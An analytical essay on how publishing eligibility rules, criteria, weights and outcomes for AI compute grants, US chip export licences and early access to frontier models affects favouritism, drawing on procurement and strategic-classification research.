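# Publishing the criteria for compute grants, AI chip export licences and access to frontier models, and its effect on favouritism

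## What governments allocate, and what they can disclose about it

Criteria disclosure means that, before deciding on any application for a public benefit, officials publish the rules for who may apply and how they will judge applications. It is common in research funding and government purchasing. One of the main arguments for it is that it makes favouritism harder, because an official who bends a published rule for a friend leaves evidence that others can find.

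The argument also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because governments now decide, or help decide, who gets several of the things AI work depends on. These include subsidised compute (processing capacity for training or running AI models), licences to export advanced AI chips, and early access to frontier models (the most capable AI systems of the day). In each case applicants want more than officials will grant.

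### Who decides, who applies and what they stand to gain

Compute schemes usually count their awards in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour. Britain's public scheme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), is a group of supercomputers that serves public researchers, academia and small and medium-sized companies, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Staff from the national research funder (UKRI) and the business and science ministry make the final awards. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered up to 8 million GPU-hours and let each project request between 50,000 and 1.4 million, so one project could take up to 17.5 per cent of the total. Winners receive compute rather than cash. For a small company doing industrial research, that compute can make up as much as 70 per cent of the project's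 eligible costs, and the company must cover the rest.

An award can also give researchers priority in the queue for computing time. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) lets every researcher with an active account use whatever capacity is free, without guaranteeing how much, and gives higher priority to jobs from the winners of its annual competition.

Chip licences involve much larger sums. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on them together with other reviewing agencies. The applicant is the exporter, in practice a chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD, rather than the foreign customer. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS judges sales of certain older chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial. Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved nearly 880,000, according to licensing data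 reported by Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (November 2026). *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, in The Straits Times, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended in October.

An export licence only gives a company permission to sell, so its value depends partly on whether the destination country lets the chips in. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, the main Hopper product at issue, were held in Hong Kong while buyers waited for Beijing to admit them. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments altogether.

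It is harder to say who decides on access to frontier models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they attack and defend computer systems. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other organisations get it. The developer and the government can then jointly choose the "trusted partners" that get early access.

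In practice, companies have done much of the choosing through their own programmes. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started Project Glasswing to give selected organisations early use of its Mythos models for finding software flaws. But the US government has shown that it can overrule a company. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes how the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to two new models for all foreign nationals. About two weeks later the authorities allowed limited access to one of them, Mythos 5, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

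The organisations that want early access include software companies, infrastructure operators and foreign government agencies. Early access mostly gives them time to repair their systems before attackers have tools of the same strength. The Indian Express reported in *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that Anthropic and its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by May with an early version of Mythos. RUSI argues that a close early-access relationship with the US government can also benefit developers, by protecting them from competitors and helping them win public contracts.

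### Favouritism, legitimate preference and error

A decision involves favouritism if it goes to an applicant because of connections, payments or loyalty rather than the scheme's stated purpose. The test is whether the decision would change if the applicant's connections, payments or loyalty were different but everything relevant to that purpose stayed the same. A charge that falls on every successful applicant alike, such as the 25 per cent that the US government takes on H200 sales to China, is not favouritism under this test, because it gives no applicant an advantage over another.

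Legitimate preferences belong to *m*. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), an earlier call, named materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies as priority areas. If a fusion group beats an equally good team of linguists under such a call, it has benefited from a preference, but the government announced that preference and any fusion group could have used it. Company programmes have similar preferences. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it would give priority to providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

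Unpublished preferences are harder to classify. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from Britain's AI testing agency until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An unnamed official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it is an evenly applied preference for American agencies, and people can debate whether it is wise. But the British agency got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and without a written policy an outsider cannot tell whether that difference had a reason.

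The definition refers to a scheme's purpose rather than its criteria because officials can write the criteria to favour someone. A ministry that writes an eligibility rule only one company can meet shows favouritism even if it follows that rule. Referring to purpose makes the definition stronger but harder to apply. When the stated purpose is as broad as national security, officials can redescribe many connections as merits. For example, a company they have known for years may seem safer to trust with a dangerous model, and may really be safer.

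Honest error is a departure from the purpose that is unrelated to *c*, such as when a reviewer misreads a budget or does not know the field. A single bad decision looks much the same whether error or favouritism produced it. The two can be distinguished over many decisions, since errors should help and hurt connected applicants about equally, while favouritism helps them. An outsider who wants to tell them apart therefore needs information on many applications, including those that failed.

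All of this takes place within officials' discretion, the range of decisions they can make without breaking a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January chip rule, lists detailed conditions but leaves approval or denial to a review it calls discretionary. The British open access call reserves a narrower discretion, the right to modify the assessment process. Officials need some discretion to deal with cases that no rule foresaw, but it also leaves room for favouritism.

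### Seven layers of disclosure

A government can publish a little about an allocation or a great deal. In the order in which they usually arise, the things it can publish are:

1. Eligibility rules: who may apply.
2. Evaluation criteria: the qualities on which officials or reviewers judge an application.
3. Weights and thresholds: how much each criterion counts, and what mark an application must reach. A formula that turns the marks into one ranking is a scoring rule.
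4. Scores: the marks that each application received.
5. Recipients: who won and how much they got, and ideally who applied and lost.
6. Reasons: why officials decided as they did, above all where they departed from the ranking.
7. Contacts: meetings, calls and letters between officials and applicants.

Criteria disclosure means publishing eligibility rules, evaluation criteria, weights and thresholds before the decision. Outcome disclosure means publishing, after the decision, who applied, how they scored, who won, what they received and why. A record of contacts fits neither term exactly, since officials can publish it while applications are still pending.

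An invented case shows what each layer lets an outsider check. Suppose a ministry has 300,000 GPU-hours to give to one company. Tarn Materials, which designs batteries, and its rival Ostler Labs both apply. A journalist follows Tarn's application.

The eligibility rules admit companies with fewer than 250 staff that have already used at least 100,000 GPU-hours. The journalist does not yet know who has applied, but can ask how many companies in the country meet the GPU-hours condition. If only two or three do, somebody may have written the rule to favour one of them. The evaluation criteria are scientific merit, need for compute and national benefit. The journalist can check whether these fit the scheme's purpose, but cannot tell which of them will decide who gets compute.

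That depends on the weights. Suppose reviewers give Tarn 60, 70 and 95 out of 100 for merit, need and benefit, and give Ostler 80, 75 and 40. If all three criteria count equally, Tarn wins by 75 to 65. If merit counts for 50 per cent, need for 30 and benefit for 20, Tarn gets 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 70, while Ostler gets 40 + 22.5 + 8 = 70.5 and wins narrowly. An official who can choose the weights after seeing the marks can therefore choose the winner without changing the criteria. Suppose the ministry has prevented this by publishing the 50-30-20 split in advance.

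Once the ministry publishes the scores, the journalist can redo the sum and see that Ostler came first. The list of recipients shows that Tarn got the hours, but nobody outside the ministry would notice the discrepancy from that list alone. The scores do not show whether Tarn deserved its 95 for national benefit. To judge that, the journalist would need Tarn's application, which is likely to contain trade secrets.

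In its statement of reasons, the ministry says it moved Tarn up because energy storage is a national priority. The journalist can check whether energy storage was on the list of priorities before the deadline, and whether other battery companies got the same lift in earlier rounds. Finally, the log of contacts shows that Tarn's founder met the deciding official twice while reviewers were at work, and that nobody from Ostler did. The meetings do not prove favouritism, but they are the *c* in the test above. Without them, the journalist would have an odd decision and no connection to link it to.

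Even a full log of this kind would miss pressure that starts inside the government. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. He could have done so without meeting any applicant.

The chip data of November 2026 show who received licences but not why. BIS approved all 150,000 chips requested for the Chinese company Tencent, although the Pentagon had listed Tencent in January 2025 as a company linked to China's military. Alibaba was not on the list when BIS approved its licences, but BIS allowed it only 75,000 of about 950,000 chips requested, or 8 per cent. Eastland and Ford noted that the document did not specify which chips the approved companies had sought. The gap might reflect a ceiling on order size,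 a security judgement about Alibaba, or lobbying, and the published figures do not rule out any of these.

It also matters who can see a layer. Under the UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, applicants receive reviewers' comments unedited, so they can spot an unfair reading of their own proposal but cannot compare it with the treatment of rivals. Legislators can sometimes see what the public cannot. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from the Office of Congressman Meeks, records that two Democratic lawmakers asked BIS for information on the H200 decision by 12 January 2026. The November figures became public only because a House committee received them from the administration and chose to post them.

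The table shows what the public can see of each good in late 2026. The compute column covers the British open access call, except where it mentions Canada. The chip column covers US licences for sales to China. The last column covers the US framework for frontier models, and includes Anthropic's own programmes where they differ from it.

| Layer | Subsidised compute | Chip export licences | Early access to frontier models |
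|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules | Published | Published | Threshold for covered models classified; Anthropic publishes who may join its verification programme |
| Evaluation criteria | Published | Conditions published; final judgement case by case | Unpublished; Anthropic names broad priorities |
| Weights and thresholds | Star ratings defined; no weights or cut-off marks in the call | Technical and volume limits published; no weights | Classified or unpublished |
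| Scores | Reviewers' comments go to the applicant only | The rule provides for no scores | Shared with developers "as appropriate" |
| Recipients | Canada reports competition results; the British call does not promise to | Partly known, through a House committee | No duty to name them; some announce themselves |
| Reasons | Feedback to the applicant only | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Contacts | No log in the call | No log for each case; press reports | Occasional official statements |

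The entries for frontier models rest on little evidence. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the administration nor the developers have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place. Anthropic did not name the Indian organisations it gave access to in June. The public learned that one Jaipur software company had the newest version of Mythos only because the company issued a press note, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). On contacts, the White House named six companies whose representatives met its AI task force on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

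People outside the government can know criteria that it has not published. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the large developers have read the US framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Knowing the rules is then itself a benefit, which officials have given to some developers before anyone applies.

The goods differ widely on these layers, which raises the questions of whether disclosure reduces favouritism in the decisions it covers and, when it does, whether influence moves elsewhere, for example to the people who draft the criteria or to decisions outside the published rules. The AI schemes are too new to have produced much measured evidence on either question. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer on which the British open access call offers time, formally launched in July 2025, and the chip rule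 and the executive order date from 2026. Most of the measured evidence comes from older fields such as procurement and tariff exemptions, and it applies to AI only by analogy.

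## How publishing criteria limits an official's discretion, and how applicants respond

Supporters of criteria disclosure expect it to deter favouritism by making favours easier to catch. The simplest version of the argument treats the official as someone who weighs a gain against a risk. Helping a friend brings a benefit *B*, which may be a bribe, a future job or just gratitude. With probability *p* somebody detects the favour, and the official then pays a penalty *F*. The official helps the friend if

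*B* > *p* × *F*.

Suppose the benefit of a favour is 10 and the penalty if it is detected is 50. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty equals the benefit, so the favour is worth the risk only below that level. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on how likely detection already was. Raising the chance from 2 to 12 per cent deters nobody in this example, while raising it from 15 to 25 per cent stops the favour.

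### Why criteria alone may barely raise detection

To catch favouritism, an outsider has to know the selection rule, the applicants' scores and who won. Somebody then has to complain, and an authority has to act on the complaint. Favouritism is unlikely to be caught if any of these steps is unlikely.

If a ministry publishes its criteria but keeps scores and recipients secret, a losing applicant might have a 10 per cent chance of learning the scores and the winner's name through a leak. If 60 per cent of applicants who learn them complain, and half of all complaints lead to a penalty, an official who shows favouritism has a 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 per cent chance of being penalised. With the numbers above, the expected penalty is 1.5 against a benefit of 10. If the ministry also publishes the scores and recipients, applicants no longer need a leak. The chance of a penalty rises to 0.6 × 0.5 =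 30 per cent and the expected penalty to 15, which is enough to deter the official. Publishing the scores without the criteria would deter much less, because nobody could tell what decision the scores should have led to.

Publishing only the criteria still helps outsiders spot crude violations, such as an award to a company with 400 staff under a scheme for companies with fewer than 250, provided the company mentions its award in public. It also gives junior staff, who can see the marks, a written rule to cite when a superior asks for a different result.

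Complaints are a weak check on favouritism even when the information is public. Laffont and Tirole (1989) noted in *Auction Design and Favoritism* that firms with a good case sometimes keep quiet because they fear worse treatment in later rounds. In the United States, a 1984 law let losing bidders protest to Congress's audit office, which then received more than 3,000 protests a year. But many protesters dropped their cases in return for large payments from the winning bidder, so a well-founded complaint did not always lead to a finding.

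Publication can also reveal favouritism across many decisions, even when no single decision looks suspicious. Laffont and Tirole pointed to a 1976 European directive that required each country to publish the share of its public contracts going to domestic firms. In most countries that share was above 95 per cent. A regulator cannot identify which contracts were favours from such a figure, but can use it to decide where to investigate.

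### How a scoring rule can carry the favour

The deterrence argument assumes that a favour breaks the published rule, but an official who helps to write the rule can do a favour without breaking it. Suppose reviewers mark applicants for a compute grant out of 10 on merit and on readiness to start. The official's friend is likely to score 6 on merit and 9 on readiness, and the friend's rival 9 on merit and 6 on readiness.

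| Weight on merit | Friend | Rival | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2 | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.8 | Rival |
| 40 per cent | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.8 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.2 | Friend |

An official who knows the field well enough to predict these marks can publish the 40 per cent weight months before the deadline, let honest reviewers do the marking and then follow the rule exactly, with almost no chance of detection. Publishing the weights in advance therefore does little to prevent favouritism by such an official. It may even encourage people seeking influence to focus on how the criteria are drafted instead of on the award decision.

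American electricity purchasing in the 1980s shows how much discretion a published scoring rule can leave. Many states made utilities buy power from independent producers through competitive bidding, with the scoring weights fixed in the call for proposals. As Laffont and Tirole described, Virginia Power put 70 per cent of the weight on economic factors, while Boston Edison put 25 per cent on price and some more on other factors with a money value. The utilities also scored subjective qualities themselves, such as a bidder's reputation or its risk of bankruptcy. One New York utility used the scores only to draw up a shortlist and then chose by judgement. A utility could have favoured a bidder at any of these points without breaking its rule, though none of this proves favouritism, since utilities have different needs.

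Laffont and Tirole, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1991, asked how a government should respond. Their model has a government, an agency that runs a purchase on its behalf, and two firms. One firm offers better quality, and the agency sometimes learns which. If the agency is honest and everyone knows the firms' costs, the government should pay for the better firm when

Δ*S* > (1 + λ) × Δβ.

Here Δ*S* is the difference in the two projects' value to consumers, Δβ is the difference in their cost, and λ is the extra cost to society of raising a unit of tax money. If the better project is worth 15 more and costs 10 more, and λ is 0.3, its extra cost to society is 13, so the government chooses it.

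Laffont and Tirole then let the agency take side payments from the firms. How much discretion the government should leave the agency now depends on whether the agency can prove what it reports. If the government cannot verify a report about quality, it does best to ignore the report and choose on cost alone, which leaves the agency no favour to sell. If the agency holds evidence that it can hide but cannot forge, the government can leave it more discretion. When the agency could collude with only one firm, and the government knows which, the government can award the contract to the other firm whenever costs are equal and the agency has shown no evidence. In the model this rule removes the harm from collusion completely, though Laffont and Tirole suspected that this result depended on their assumption that costs take only two values. When the agency could collude with either firm, small differences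 in quality should count for less than they would under an honest agency.

They presented the advice to ignore unverifiable reports as an extreme case. An agency that is itself harmed by poor quality has a reason to tell the truth, and the government can then make some use of its reports. The advice would also be hard to follow in research funding, because scientific merit is mostly a matter of judgement and a compute scheme that ignored it would lose its purpose.

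Burguet and Che (2004), in *Competitive procurement with corruption*, studied a buyer who announces the scoring rule in advance and still relies on a corrupt assessor. Each firm offers a quality, a price and a secret bribe, and its score is quality minus price. The assessor can overstate the quality of the higher briber by up to *k* points. Let *A* be the better firm's lead in points under honest assessment. If *k* is at most a third of *A*, the better firm always wins. Above that level, its chance of winning is

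1/2 + *A* / (6*k*).

If the better firm leads by 6 points, it is certain to win when the assessor can add 2 points. Its chance of winning falls to 67 per cent when the assessor can add 6 points, and to 58 per cent when the assessor can add 12. The better firm cannot profitably guarantee a win by outbidding its rival in bribes, because the rival varies its bribes unpredictably and an offer that beat all of them would cost more than a certain win is worth.

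In the model, the better firm also has no reason to complain when the distortion is largest. Bribery weakens competition on price, so both firms can charge more. Once *k* is larger than about 1.24 times *A*, even the better firm earns more than it would under an honest assessor.

The buyer's best response is to give quality less weight than it deserves, because a false quality point then changes the total score by less. The better firm wins again, but it delivers lower quality and keeps some extra profit. In a related result, Burguet (2017) found that when a contractor can bribe an inspector after winning, the best contract requires less quality from both inefficient contractors and the most efficient ones.

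In Burguet and Che's model, assessors are never caught, and the limit *k* is how far they can stretch a mark. In their example, an official buying high-speed trains could not rank a conventional train above the newest French or German model but could easily argue for either of those two. Disclosure might help by making *k* smaller. A published definition of each mark, like the star ratings in the British open access call, gives an assessor less room than a bare heading such as "national benefit".

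### How applicants game a known rule

Both models push officials towards criteria that outsiders can check, such as price, staff numbers or past use of compute. Applicants can often change these without improving their projects. Such gaming, which meets the letter of a criterion but not its purpose, is the main argument against full disclosure. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), for example, describes how a borrower can spread spending over several cards to improve a credit score without becoming any less likely to default.

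University rankings are another example. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools responded to the *U.S. News* ranking, which published its weights: 40 per cent for reputation, 25 for selectivity, 20 for job placement and 15 for resources. Some schools cut their number of full-time students to raise median test scores, and some created make-work jobs for their graduates to raise employment figures.

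Published criteria can still select well if the people who set them expect gaming. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game with two moves. A "jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A "contestant" sees the rule and changes their data if acceptance is worth the money or effort required. The jury wants to classify people by their original data.

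Their opening example is school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who learn that a school counts books can buy more. Suppose the school wants families with at least 50 books, and a place is worth enough that a family will buy up to 100 more to get one. If the school requires 50 books, everyone qualifies. If it requires 150, only families that started with at least 50 can qualify. The school then admits the families it wants under a fully public rule, but many of them have bought books nobody will read, and the jury's objective in this model does not count that waste.

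Hardt and colleagues proved that a jury can come arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy with a practical amount of computation when gaming costs have a simple form. In this form, each position has a set cost and moving between two positions costs the difference, as with books. For gaming costs in general, they showed that even coming reasonably close is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient method to exist. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their approach did better than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

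The school could set the right bar because it knew what books cost and every family paid the same price. In the model in *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), people differ in their natural action, meaning what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, meaning how easily they can do more than that. An observer sees only the final action and cannot tell how much of it is natural. As the stakes rise, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action, which is what the observer wants to know.

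A hypothetical example shows why. Two laboratories have a true readiness of 7 and 5, but the weaker one employs professional grant writers and can inflate its score four times as much as the stronger one. For a small award, the weaker laboratory adds 1 point and the stronger adds 0.25, so the stronger still wins by 7.25 to 6. For an award worth four times as much, the weaker laboratory adds 4 points and the stronger adds 1, so the weaker wins by 9 to 8. The award goes to the less ready laboratory even though the official favoured nobody. If grant-writing skill is concentrated in large organisations, they will win too often even when the criteria are published.

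Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's actions to additional observers can make those actions less informative to the existing ones. Outcome disclosure could have this effect. If a ministry publishes every applicant's marks and investors start to use them, a high mark has value beyond the compute it wins. Applicants then have more reason to inflate their applications, and the ministry learns less from them.

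How much this matters depends on what applicants do to raise their marks. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik treat that effort as gaming that produces nothing of value. That assumption fits a laboratory that only polishes its wording, but if a published criterion on efficient use of compute leads a laboratory to rewrite its software to need fewer GPU-hours, publishing it has improved the project.

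### Hidden and random weights

Officials can respond to gaming by hiding how much each criterion counts. The idea dates back at least to 1830, when Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study every subject if they could not tell which part the examiners would test. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood made a similar argument in 2004 about hospitals in England, which had learned to game published performance indicators.

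Ederer and colleagues worked out when it is a good idea to leave people unsure which formula will decide their reward. In their model, an employer wants workers to put effort into two tasks, but only the workers know which task they find easier. If the employer announces simple pay rates for each task, it cannot get both types of worker to work on both tasks, even if it offers a choice of contracts. So the employer commits to tossing a coin between two pay formulas, each rewarding a different task more. The workers know both formulas but not how the coin will land, so those who dislike risk divide their effort more evenly.

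The drawback of the coin toss is that workers bear more risk, and the employer has to pay them for it. A published formula is better if workers have no private knowledge about which task suits them, if they hardly mind risk, or if the employer gains little from balanced effort. Ederer and colleagues proved that the coin toss is better in some settings, including when workers only slightly prefer one task to the other, and when they strongly dislike risk and the employer can measure their performance accurately.

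In public schemes, random weights could restrain small applicants more than large ones. A start-up that needs one particular grant has a lot to lose, so it may well improve both its merit and its readiness. A large company that applies to many schemes can risk losing one, so it may go on specialising.

The opacity in this model is also unusual, because the employer publishes the criteria and both possible sets of weights and hides only the result of a random draw that nobody controls. In the compute example, a ministry could announce that merit would count for either 60 or 40 per cent, and draw between the two in public after the deadline. The friend would win in one case and the rival in the other, and the official could not choose which. Ederer and colleagues note that letting the employer choose the formula afterwards gives workers similar incentives. But the employer in their model has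 no friends among the workers, and an official with a friend among the applicants could use that choice to favour the friend.

An official can also favour an applicant just by telling them the unpublished weights. Suppose two applicants would each score 7 on merit and 7 on readiness, and each has time to raise one mark by 2 points or both marks by 1. Merit counts for 60 per cent of the total and readiness for 40 per cent, but these weights are unpublished. An applicant who does not know them sensibly raises both marks and gets a total of 8. An applicant who learns them from the official raises only merit and gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2. The informed applicant wins even though every mark is accurate and the ministry has applied its rule correctly. If the ministry had published the weights, both applicants would have scored 8.2. Stan saw the same advantage in the large developers' preview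 of the US review framework.

Hardt and colleagues argued that secrecy is not a robust defence against gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. They accepted, however, that their kind of analysis might show that secrecy is sometimes necessary.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled applicants who arrive one after another and cannot see the current rule, but know the earlier rules and adapt to a weighted average of them. University applicants are in a similar position when they can see only previous years' cut-off scores. Hiding the rule increased the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes. Applicants who cannot meet a published rule have no reason to change their data, so the decision-maker learns from their true data. If the rule is hidden, they may guess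 wrongly and change their data anyway, and the decision-maker then learns from distorted data.

The size of the loss depends on γ, the weight between 0 and 1 that applicants give to older rules. In some conditions mistakes grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or about ten if γ is 0.9. In others the factor is the number of different true profiles that applicants can disguise as the same one. These are worst-case results, and they assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly and that applicants can learn from earlier rules. Applicants in the first round of a new scheme have no earlier rules to infer from, so secrecy is more likely to work then than in the fifth annual round.

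### When publishing decisions makes them worse

Officials respond to publicity too. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) studies experts who want to appear competent. It finds that they choose better when the public can see the consequences of their decisions, but when the public can see the decisions themselves, they may ignore what they know and do whatever a competent expert would be likely to do.

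Prat's numerical example can be applied to export licences. Half of the buyers are secretly military and the rest are civilian. Half of the licensing officials are able and the rest are poor, but none of them know their own ability. An able official recognises every military buyer but is right about civilian buyers only half the time. A poor official is right only half the time about either kind. The truth about each buyer comes out later.

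Officials who follow their own judgement correctly classify three-quarters of military buyers and half of civilian ones, or 5/8 of buyers overall. But if the public can see each decision, an official who passes a military buyer as civilian must be a poor one, because able officials never make that mistake. Able and poor officials are equally likely to mistake a civilian buyer for a military one, so that error doesn't show which type an official is. Calling every buyer military is therefore the safe choice for an official's reputation. If all officials do this, they are right only half the time, and the public can no longer tell able officials from poor ones.

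If the public sees only whether each decision was right, officials follow their own judgement, because being right is the best way to look able. A success raises the public's estimate of the probability that the official is able from 50 to 60 per cent, and a failure lowers it to about 33 per cent.

The harm arises only when one answer is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able officials in the example were also right about at least 75 per cent of civilian buyers, they would follow their judgement even in public. Publishing decisions would then do no harm and would help people see who was good at the job. Prat also showed that the easier consequences are to observe, the more of the decision a government can safely reveal.

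Prat's result applies to publishing individual judgements, such as a named reviewer's marks, not to publishing criteria before a decision. The officials in his model care about their reputation and take no bribes, so the result does not show that secrecy reduces favouritism. It is mainly an argument about when to publish. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, releases the working papers behind a decision only after the government has carried it out, when people can begin to judge the results. For a compute grant, that might mean publishing reviewers' reports when the project ends.

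### When vagueness serves the purpose

The models that favour opacity all assume that whoever keeps the secret wants a good result. The observer in Frankel and Kartik's model wants accurate information, and the employer in Ederer and colleagues' model wants balanced work. An official who wants to help a friend could use the same arguments for secrecy. To tell the cases apart, it helps to ask whether vagueness would improve an honest official's choice and how much abuse it would allow if the official were dishonest.

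An unseen examination limits both gaming by candidates and favouritism by the examiner. Candidates know the syllabus but not the questions, which discourages them from studying only part of it. The examiner sets the questions before reading any answers, and everyone gets the same paper. A funding scheme can copy this if the ministry publishes its criteria and fixes their exact weights before the deadline, but keeps the weights in a sealed record with an auditor until it publishes them with the results. This stops applicants from tailoring their bids to the weights and the official from changing the weights after seeing the bids. The official could still leak the weights or choose them to favour a friend. Drawing the weights at random in public after the deadline would prevent both, but applicants would face more risk.

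A clause that lets officials consider "other relevant factors" after reading the applications is much worse than sealed weights, which would protect against gaming about as well without letting an official pick the winner. The clause may still be necessary for cases that nobody foresaw. Laffont and Tirole's result on evidence suggests limiting the damage by requiring officials to follow the published ranking unless they can show verifiable evidence for departing from it. This requirement would be strictest when the departure would help an applicant with known connections.

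The case for keeping eligibility rules secret is weak, since applicants need them to decide whether to apply. It is stronger for the exact weights on things that applicants can easily change. The case for secrecy also weakens once a ministry has closed a round, because nobody can game that round any more and applicants to future rounds will learn from past awards anyway. The risk of gaming therefore cannot by itself justify a refusal to name the winners. Governments sometimes have other grounds for secrecy, such as trade secrets or the security of classified tests, but they must defend those separately.

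The right amount of discretion may also depend on the size of the award. Auriol (2004), in *The Cost of Corruption in Procurement and Public Purchase*, concluded that governments should use competitive bidding for large purchases and let officials buy freely for small ones. For medium-sized purchases, Auriol found it best to leave officials some discretion over how they choose the winner, even though this makes corruption possible.

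## What studies of procurement, tariff exemptions and judging found

Economists have tested several of these arguments on public purchasing, where governments award thousands of similar contracts and record who won and at what price. The law often requires a different procedure for contracts above a set value, so researchers can compare contracts just above that threshold with contracts just below it, which should differ only in the procedure. This method, called regression discontinuity, comes close to an experiment as long as officials cannot choose which side of the threshold a contract falls on.

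### Publicity before the award

In Italy, buyers had to advertise an auction in the regional official gazette and two provincial newspapers if its value passed a threshold. Below the threshold, they only had to post a notice on their own board. Coviello and Mariniello (2014), in *Publicity requirements in public procurement*, found that the wider publicity attracted more bidders and raised the winning rebate, the winner's discount on the buyer's maximum price. In an early draft, Coviello and Mariniello (2008) estimated that moving from local to regional publicity brought in 50 per cent more bidders and took a further 5 per cent off the price.

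This is good evidence that publicity saves money, but weaker evidence about its effect on favouritism. The advertisements alerted firms to auctions but did not change how the buyer would choose between them. It is also hard to tell from the winners whether favouritism fell. In another version of the study, *The Role of Publicity Requirements on Entry and Auctions Outcomes*, Coviello and Mariniello found that firms from outside the region won more of the widely advertised auctions, as one would expect if publicity reduced local favouritism. But small companies won fewer of them, and the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly. A likelier explanation than favouritism is that large, efficient firms heard about more auctions and won them, but an auditor who treats repeat wins as a warning sign would have concluded that publicity made favouritism worse.

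*Lights on the Shadows of Public Procurement* (Bauhr, Czibik and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to criteria disclosure, because it separates what European buyers publish before an award from what they publish afterwards. It found substantially lower corruption risks where buyers were more transparent, and information published before the award accounted for most of the difference. The paper attributes this to insiders in the bidding process, such as rival firms, who can use the information to watch the buyer and each other.

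This finding seems to conflict with the earlier argument that publishing criteria alone barely raises the chance of detection. Both can be true if losing bidders in public purchasing usually learn who won. They would then already know part of the outcome, and a detailed call for tenders would give them criteria to check it against. In that case, the finding would apply less well to a scheme that publishes its criteria but keeps the winners secret.

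One risk measure in this research was single bidding, where a buyer receives only one offer. Open Contracting Partnership's *Greater transparency in calls for tenders could save Europe billions* (2017) describes how the researchers compared single bidding with survey answers about what people would do if their preferred party were involved in a corruption case. They could vote for another party, stay loyal or not vote. Transparent calls for tenders were associated with a significantly larger fall in single bidding in regions where more people said they would switch parties. This fits the idea that disclosure works only if somebody is ready to punish what it reveals.

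Both results are correlations, and buyers who write full calls for tenders may have been more honest to begin with. A single bid is also only a rough sign of favouritism, since a remote town may have just one builder who can do the job.

### What buyers do with more discretion

Several governments have loosened their purchasing rules for smaller contracts, which let researchers study how officials used the extra discretion. In 2006 the Czech Republic introduced a simplified procedure for contracts worth up to 20 million koruna, under which public bodies could choose in advance which firms to consider. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found an unusual number of contracts valued just below the new thresholds. The pattern was clear in construction and services but weaker in goods, perhaps because their prices are easier to look up. The winners of the manipulated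 contracts were three times as likely to be anonymous firms, which can hide their owners. Hidden ownership prevents outsiders from checking whether a winner has ties to officials, though it does not prove favouritism.

Bunching also undermines regression discontinuity, as Palguta and Pertold pointed out. Suppose ten jobs would cost 21 million koruna and ten would cost 19 million, and two buyers in each group want to hire a friend. If every buyer values the job honestly, friends get two of the ten contracts below the threshold, or 20 per cent. If the two buyers above the threshold who want to hire friends write down 19.9 million instead, friends get four of the twelve contracts below it, or 33 per cent. A researcher who assumed that nobody had moved a contract would overstate the effect of discretion on a typical purchase.

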